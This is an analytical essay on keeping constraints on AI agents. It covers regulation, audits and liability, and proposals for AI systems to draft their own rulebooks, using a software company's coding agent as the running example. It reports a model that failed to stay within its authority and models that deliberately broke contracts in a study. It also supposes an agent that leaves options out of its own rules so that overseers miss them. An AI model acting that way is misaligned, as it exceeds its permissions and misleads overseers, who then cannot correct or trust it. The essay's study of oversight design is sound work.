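A week later OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The documentation for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

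These decisions are evidence that competition does not always loosen constraints. Both companies gave up time in a fast-moving market without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But most of the pauses lasted only weeks, far less than the years Karnofsky thought the old Anthropic policy might require.

### Whether tightening has to wait for an incident

Most of the tightening in 2026 followed embarrassing failures. The illustration suggests that this is because an incident makes the owner's expected loss look larger, so a constraint that seemed too burdensome becomes worth having again. The effect may fade if the next year passes without another incident and the agent's work keeps growing more valuable.

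Owners sometimes act earlier. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, although recent incidents had probably made it more cautious.

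The 2025 case suggests that a public commitment to specific safeguards can make a developer act before an incident, at least while the cost of following it remains reasonable. Anthropic had already made such a commitment, and it says it could introduce the safeguards at a reasonable cost. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse without something very much like the policy. The safeguards needed cooperation from many teams with other priorities, which the written commitment helped to secure.

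### Laws, audits and liability

Governments can help keep constraints in place by making them harder to drop. Anthropic cites laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice as examples of governments starting to require leading developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund add that California's law requires quarterly reports on such risks.

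An audit goes further than publication because an outsider checks whether the company did what it said. In September 2026, the US president and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026), but nobody can enforce it in court.

Neither publication nor an audit makes a developer pay for other people's losses. If an auditor reports that the software company has dropped its review, the $20m loss still falls on the customers unless they leave, sue or persuade a regulator to act. Liability changes the company's decision more directly, but it works poorly for a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay, or for harm that nobody can trace to a particular agent. A legal requirement to keep the review would avoid both problems,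 but it would again be difficult to write a rule that still makes sense when the agent changes.

A law that applies to every competitor also weakens the argument that a developer shouldn't pause while its rivals continue. Anthropic relied on that argument when it dropped its pause commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that, by the same reasoning, the company should be pressing harder for regulation than it has so far.

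### When pressure leads to loosening

Premise 5 is that tight constraints burden those who keep them and put them under pressure to loosen them. The evidence supports this well. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its commitment, and large numbers of its users switched off permission checks even though no rival forced them to.

Whether owners relax a constraint depends on who bears the losses it prevents and how much of a burden it is. A company has good reason to keep protecting a database whose loss would ruin it, even as its agent becomes more productive. It has much less reason to keep a slow review that mainly protects strangers, unless the law or its customers make it pay for those strangers' losses. Human approval of every step is especially likely to disappear, because it takes more time as the number of steps grows, while the reviewer's attention declines. A spending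 cap or an automated check is little more of a burden when the agent does twice as much work, so its owner has less to gain by removing it.

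## Letting AI systems draft their own procedures

A company whose rules have many gaps or slow work down too much could replace them with better ones instead of dropping them. If the designer can't foresee the cases an agent will meet, an AI system that can foresee them could write the procedure, and the designer would only have to approve it.

This proposal mainly targets premises 2 and 4, that capable agents meet more cases the rules don't cover and that designers repair the gaps too slowly. It could also reduce the pressure to loosen constraints, since a rule that fits the work better blocks less of it. It does less about premise 3, because an agent can misread a rule no matter who wrote it.

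Anthropic has responded to the same difficulty by relying more on the model's judgement. Its 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, acknowledges that rules "fail to anticipate every situation", in a passage quoted in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026). The proposal considered here keeps the rules, which are easier to check than judgement, but has AI systems draft them.

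### Four versions of the proposal

Suppose the software company wants new rules for the coding agent that repairs its payment system. It could use AI in at least four ways, which differ in how much the AI writes and what a human approves.

| Version | Who writes the rules | Who ratifies them |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts its own rules | The coding agent | An engineer approves the rulebook before it takes effect |
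| A separate AI drafts them | A model that takes no part in the repairs | An engineer approves the rulebook before it takes effect |
| An AI fills gaps as they arise | Engineers write the rulebook, and an AI decides cases it doesn't cover | The company approves the arrangement in advance and may review decisions later |
| An AI searches a human draft for omissions | Engineers, after reading the AI's list of cases they missed | Engineers accept or reject each suggestion |

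The coding agent probably has the most information about what it can do, so its draft could cover the most cases, but it also has the most to gain from a lenient draft. A separate drafter has no direct stake in the repairs, but it has to learn what the agent can do, either from somebody else or by testing the agent.

The gap-filler acts rather like a judge, in that the coding agent relies on its decisions without anyone ratifying them first. If an engineer had to approve each one, the company would be back to an ask-first rule and its queue of requests. The omission-searcher has the least power of the four, because nothing it writes binds the agent until an engineer turns it into a rule.

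### What developers already do

Developers have used models in parts of this work for some time, though people have mostly controlled the text. *Living constitutions* (2026) traces how Anthropic's guiding document changed. The 2023 constitution was a list of short rules that Anthropic selected from existing sources, including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and the rules Google DeepMind wrote for its Sparrow chatbot. The main author of the current one is the philosopher Amanda Askell, who drew on the knowledge of researchers who had worked with Claude. In its acknowledgements, Anthropic also credits several Claude models with commenting on drafts and, in some cases, writing first-draft text.

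This combines the first version with the fourth. Claude models helped write and criticise the constitution that governs Claude models, and Anthropic's staff decided what to keep. But the constitution is mostly about values and judgement, so it is little evidence of whether a model can write a good procedure for repairing a payment system.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is a smaller example that comes closer to separate drafting. The researchers used generative AI to construct and refine a scoring rubric derived from a constitution, produce test questions, score the responses and evaluate the model's behaviour. They reviewed all AI-assisted writing and code themselves and took responsibility for the result. Because they used AI at so many stages, a misreading of the constitution could affect the rubric, the questions and the scores.

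Revising a rule can also make it clearer without extending it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents revisions to rules for AI models that narrow the range of interpretations without changing the meaning much. Such a revision would help with the agent that took "no chat messages" to include security alerts. It wouldn't help with a case the original rule didn't cover, because preserving the rule's meaning also preserves its omissions.

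### Checking a draft for what it leaves out

Supporters of AI drafting can point out that checking work is often easier than producing it. An engineer who would never have thought of a rule about corrupt backups can see at once that it is a good idea. The AI can also redraft a rulebook overnight when the agent gets a new tool, whereas a committee of engineers might need a month.

Consider how an engineer would check this draft:

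1. The agent must get an engineer's approval before changing the live payment database.
2. The agent may change the payment service's settings once the tests have passed.
3. The agent must log every change.
4. The agent may do nothing else.

The second rule lets the agent point the service at a different database without approval, because one of the service's settings determines which database it uses. This defeats the first rule. The draft needs an exception for that setting. Every line is reasonable, and the last one prohibits anything the draft doesn't permit, so an engineer can read all four carefully without noticing that the exception is missing.

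To find the omission, the engineer has to ask what the agent could do with the settings, which is the same question the drafter should have asked. The premise that checking is easier holds for what a draft contains and largely fails for what it leaves out. If P is the set of actions the rules permit, the draft is safe only if

every action in P is acceptable.

An engineer can show that the draft is unsafe by finding one bad action in P, but to confirm that it is safe, they have to rule out bad actions throughout P, which may be enormous.

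If someone names a bad action the agent could take, such as redirecting the service, an engineer can try it on a copy of the system and see the result within minutes. Checking an alleged omission can therefore be easy even when searching for omissions is hard, which is the best argument for the fourth version.

Suppose an engineer's draft has ten serious omissions, and an AI returns a list of 60 possible ones, of which eight are real. Checking each takes 15 minutes, so the engineer spends 15 hours on the list and ends up with a much better draft. Two serious omissions remain, and nothing on the list points to them. The engineer may also dismiss a real one if its harm is hard to demonstrate, for example when a change makes the server slightly easier to break into.

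### Models that negotiate and perform contracts

Whether an AI would draft better procedures than the engineer depends partly on whether models think of contingencies without being told to. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* with three recent models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. One model played a caterer and another a customer who needed pizza, pasta and soup every week. They had up to 50 rounds to agree on an 11-week contract, written in ordinary English, that covered prices, deliveries and payments.

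The researchers varied how unpredictable the caterer's supplies were. In the most unpredictable settings, mozzarella cost either $1 or $3, anything from half to all of an order arrived, and up to two units of each ingredient spoiled each week. A sensible contract would provide for this, for example by letting the caterer make up a shortfall the following week, replace a missing pizza with two portions of pasta, or accept a smaller payment.

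The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and none of the contracts included any of these clauses. Lack of information can't fully explain the omission, because the researchers had told the caterer how prices, losses and spoilage would vary. The caterer may have been reluctant to draw attention to its own unreliability, which is one reason people leave terms out of contracts.

Many of the contracts were still decent. If the caterer and the customer both tried to comply, they would have had, on average, a 90% chance of completing the contract without a breach. Where supplies were predictable, the models did well. But in one of the two most unpredictable settings, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that left both sides better off on average. A simple negotiating program, which started with high demands and gradually lowered them, did better than the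 models.

Sajja and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompts that warned of the risks and suggested contingency clauses. The models included more of these clauses, but they did little to make the contracts easier to fulfil. If the software company tells an AI drafter to cover contingencies, the drafter will probably produce clauses about them, and an engineer who counts the clauses may think the rulebook is more complete than it is.

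In a separate test, the researchers gave the models 180 contracts to carry out. The researchers had generated the contracts, so any terms the models broke were not ones they had negotiated. The test comprised 4,860 games. In the games summarised below, each model faced a program that kept its side of the contract until the model broke it.

| Player | Broke the contract first, as customer | Broke the contract first, as caterer |
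|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |
| Program designed to comply | 0% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. By then the caterer had no sanction left, because all it could do was stop delivering. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, which relied on a language model, classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches and 55.6% of the caterers' as deliberate.

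Sajja and colleagues told the models simply to maximise their own gains, whereas a coding agent would have different instructions. When the prompt told the models not to break the contract first, or reminded them that they might want to deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, and their gains fell too. The experiment therefore shows that agreeing on a rule isn't enough to make an agent follow it when its instructions reward something else, whether or not the agent drafted the rule. It doesn't show that models generally ignore rules.

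### Models that reconstruct missing terms

Models look much more capable when somebody else has found the gap. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a clause, and described a dispute that the clause would settle. They asked people and models to choose the outcome from four options.

In one contract, a drinks company agreed to buy all its bottles from one manufacturer. In the invented dispute, the company forecast that it would need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them after the manufacturer had made them. The hidden clause required the company to pay for stock made based on a forecast, but many lawyers assumed it owed money only for signed orders.

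Across three such contracts, members of the public chose the right answer 55% of the time, practising lawyers and judges 59%, and six leading models 88% on average. The models did about as well on 119 other commercial contracts, most of them filed too recently to have been in the models' training data. This is good evidence for the third version of the proposal, in which an AI fills gaps as they arise. The rest of a rulebook probably reveals a lot about what its drafters would have wanted in a case they left out.

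Much of the models' success came from knowing what contracts usually provide. They scored 68% on the original three without seeing the contract at all, only its title and the dispute. When the hidden clause in the larger set followed the usual legal or commercial practice, they were right 93.6% of the time. When it reversed the usual practice, they were right 59.8% of the time. (A model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the split is approximate.)

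An AI that filled gaps in the coding agent's procedures would have the same tendency. Most companies restart a payment service when it freezes. If this company's bank settles its accounts at midnight and a restart would duplicate the transfers, the correct instruction is unusual, and the AI is more likely to get it wrong. Companies therefore need detailed procedures most where their systems differ from those of other companies.

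Arbel and Hoffman's test also leaves out the hardest part of the drafter's job, which is noticing the gap. They told the models where the clause was missing and what had gone wrong. Each question also had a right answer because people had once agreed on one, so the results are weaker evidence about cases where the parties disagreed or where no one had thought about the matter.

Arbel and Hoffman doubt that the method works at all for contracts that machines write. In a contract between people, the visible terms are evidence about the missing ones because all of them came from the same bargain. If one AI drafts the coding agent's rules and another fills the gaps, the second may predict very accurately what the first would have written, but it would no longer be recovering what anyone at the company wanted. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the instructions people give a drafting AI might become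 the new evidence of their intentions. The company would then have to keep those instructions and write them carefully, explaining its aims well enough that a later reader could apply them.

They also describe using a gap-filler before any dispute arises. If the parties name a model in their contract, they can ask it before signing how it would fill each gap, and add a clause wherever they dislike the answer. A company could test its rulebook the same way, but it would have to supply the cases or have an AI invent them, so the exercise would catch only the gaps those cases exposed.

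### Firms that write their own safety plans

Governments have long let the people they regulate write some of their own rules. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, analyses the practice. The regulator requires each firm to study its own hazards and write a plan for controlling them, instead of prescribing equipment or setting a limit on harm. Coglianese and Lazer argue that this suits industries where firms differ too much for one set of rules and the regulator can't easily measure results. Both conditions hold for a company with a capable AI agent.

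Food safety is a standard example. US meat and poultry plants must identify the steps where contamination could occur, set limits for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, and record that they kept to them. Each plant writes its own plan, and government inspectors check whether it is adequate and whether staff follow it. A 1989 Massachusetts law required large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less of them. A certified planner had to sign the plan, but the firm didn't have to carry it out.

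In a 2007 study, the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in states with planning laws of this kind to factories elsewhere. Factories under the laws cut their toxic releases more, although the difference seems to have faded after several years. Firms report these releases themselves, so some of the difference may come from changes in reporting. Still, the result suggests that making the better-informed party write the plan can do some good, even when the regulator couldn't have written it. One would expect the effect to fade if firms found the cheap improvements first and then treated each new plan as paperwork.

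A meat plant has reason to write a good plan, because it may lose its business and its managers may face prosecution if customers fall ill. The software company has nothing to take away from its coding agent if the agent writes a bad one. The plant's inspectors have also seen many other plants and know what a plan usually includes, whereas the company's engineers may never have seen a rulebook for an agent as capable as this one.

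### Drafters that keep silent

An agent that drafts its own rules may omit an option it wants to keep, for the same reasons an investment manager might not mention certain funds. For example, it could leave out the database setting and include a general permission to change settings for the engineers to approve. The engineers couldn't tell from the draft whether the agent left the setting out deliberately or by mistake.

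Using a separate drafter removes the direct incentive if the drafter has different aims, which a second copy of the same model may not have. The company also loses some of the agent's knowledge and has to pay for enough testing to replace it. A cheaper compromise is to let the agent write the draft and have a separate AI search it for omissions. Leaving something out then keeps an option open for the agent only if the searcher misses the omission. Developers could reward the searcher for each real omission it finds, but they would then have to stop it from padding its list with trivial ones.

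A program can do part of the search by listing every setting the agent's account can change. The list will include the setting that selects the database, even if nobody has thought of misusing it. The engineers then have to justify each entry or remove the agent's access to that setting. This review takes time, and the list for a modern system may have thousands of entries. It also misses harm that arises only when several individually harmless changes combine.

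### Models that miss the same things

The searcher helps less if it overlooks what the drafter overlooked. Arbel and Hoffman found that their six models tended to fail on the same contracts, with an average correlation of 0.54 between the errors of any two models. All six got the same five of the 119 contracts wrong, and on two of those they all gave the same wrong answer.

The correlation makes a large difference. If two models each make errors in a fraction p of cases, and their errors have correlation r, both are wrong in a fraction

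p² + r·p(1 − p)

of cases. With p at 13%, close to the models' average, two independent models would both be wrong in 1.7% of cases. With r at 0.54, they would both be wrong in about 7.8%. A second model still removes some errors, but far fewer than the company would expect if it treated the two as independent.

Arbel and Hoffman recommend treating disagreement between models as a signal to look more closely. This offers no protection when the models all make the same mistake. Models from different developers may share fewer errors, although the six in this study came from six developers and still shared many. Human specialists probably miss different things than the models do, so a few hours of a security engineer's time may add more than a third model. Those hours are expensive, and the engineer may not understand the agent's newest abilities.

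A company can at least measure the problem by adapting Arbel and Hoffman's method. It could remove ten important exceptions from a rulebook it trusts, give the rest to the searcher without saying where the gaps are, and count how many the searcher finds. If the searcher finds seven, the engineers have a rough idea of how far to trust it when it reports no gaps. The estimate will probably be too optimistic for new kinds of agent, because the test can include only exceptions that someone had already thought of.

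### Drafts that nobody reads

Even a good draft needs somebody to approve it, and an AI can write rules much faster than an engineer can read them. If it proposes 60 amendments a week and an engineer needs 15 minutes to understand each one, reviewing them all takes 15 hours a week. An engineer who spends only two hours can understand eight of them. If the engineer approves the rest anyway, the AI is in effect deciding most of the rules, even though the engineer still has the formal authority.

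Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more often than single requests for permission, which suggests that reviewers might look more closely at amendments if they received them together. The company could collect amendments into one monthly edition with a fixed maximum length, and have its engineers set aside a day to review it. Waiting for each edition would give up some of the speed that made AI drafting attractive.

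An amendment that only restricts the agent could take effect immediately and lapse after a week unless an engineer confirms it, while one that gives the agent more freedom would need approval first. This would close gaps quickly without letting the drafter widen the agent's permissions. But restrictions can also do harm. A sudden ban on restarting the payment service could leave customers unable to pay for a weekend, so the engineers would have to exempt emergency repairs.

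Reviewers may also judge specific cases better than the text of a rule. For each amendment, an AI could show the engineer several situations in which the old and new rules lead to different actions, and the engineer could say which action is right. The company should have another model or a person choose the situations, because the drafter could leave out the awkward ones. The company can also slip in an amendment it knows to be bad, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, to check whether reviewers are still reading. Such tests take staff time and may annoy the reviewers, but without them the company can't tell whether anyone scrutinized a rulebook before approving it.

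The gap-filler is the hardest to supervise this way because it acts on its decisions before anyone sees them. A company could confine it to repairs it can undo, let each decision expire after a few days, and have an engineer read a random sample of the decisions. Cases with irreversible consequences would still go to a person. In those cases, a mistaken rule also does the most damage, and the engineer is most likely to need help understanding the agent's proposal.
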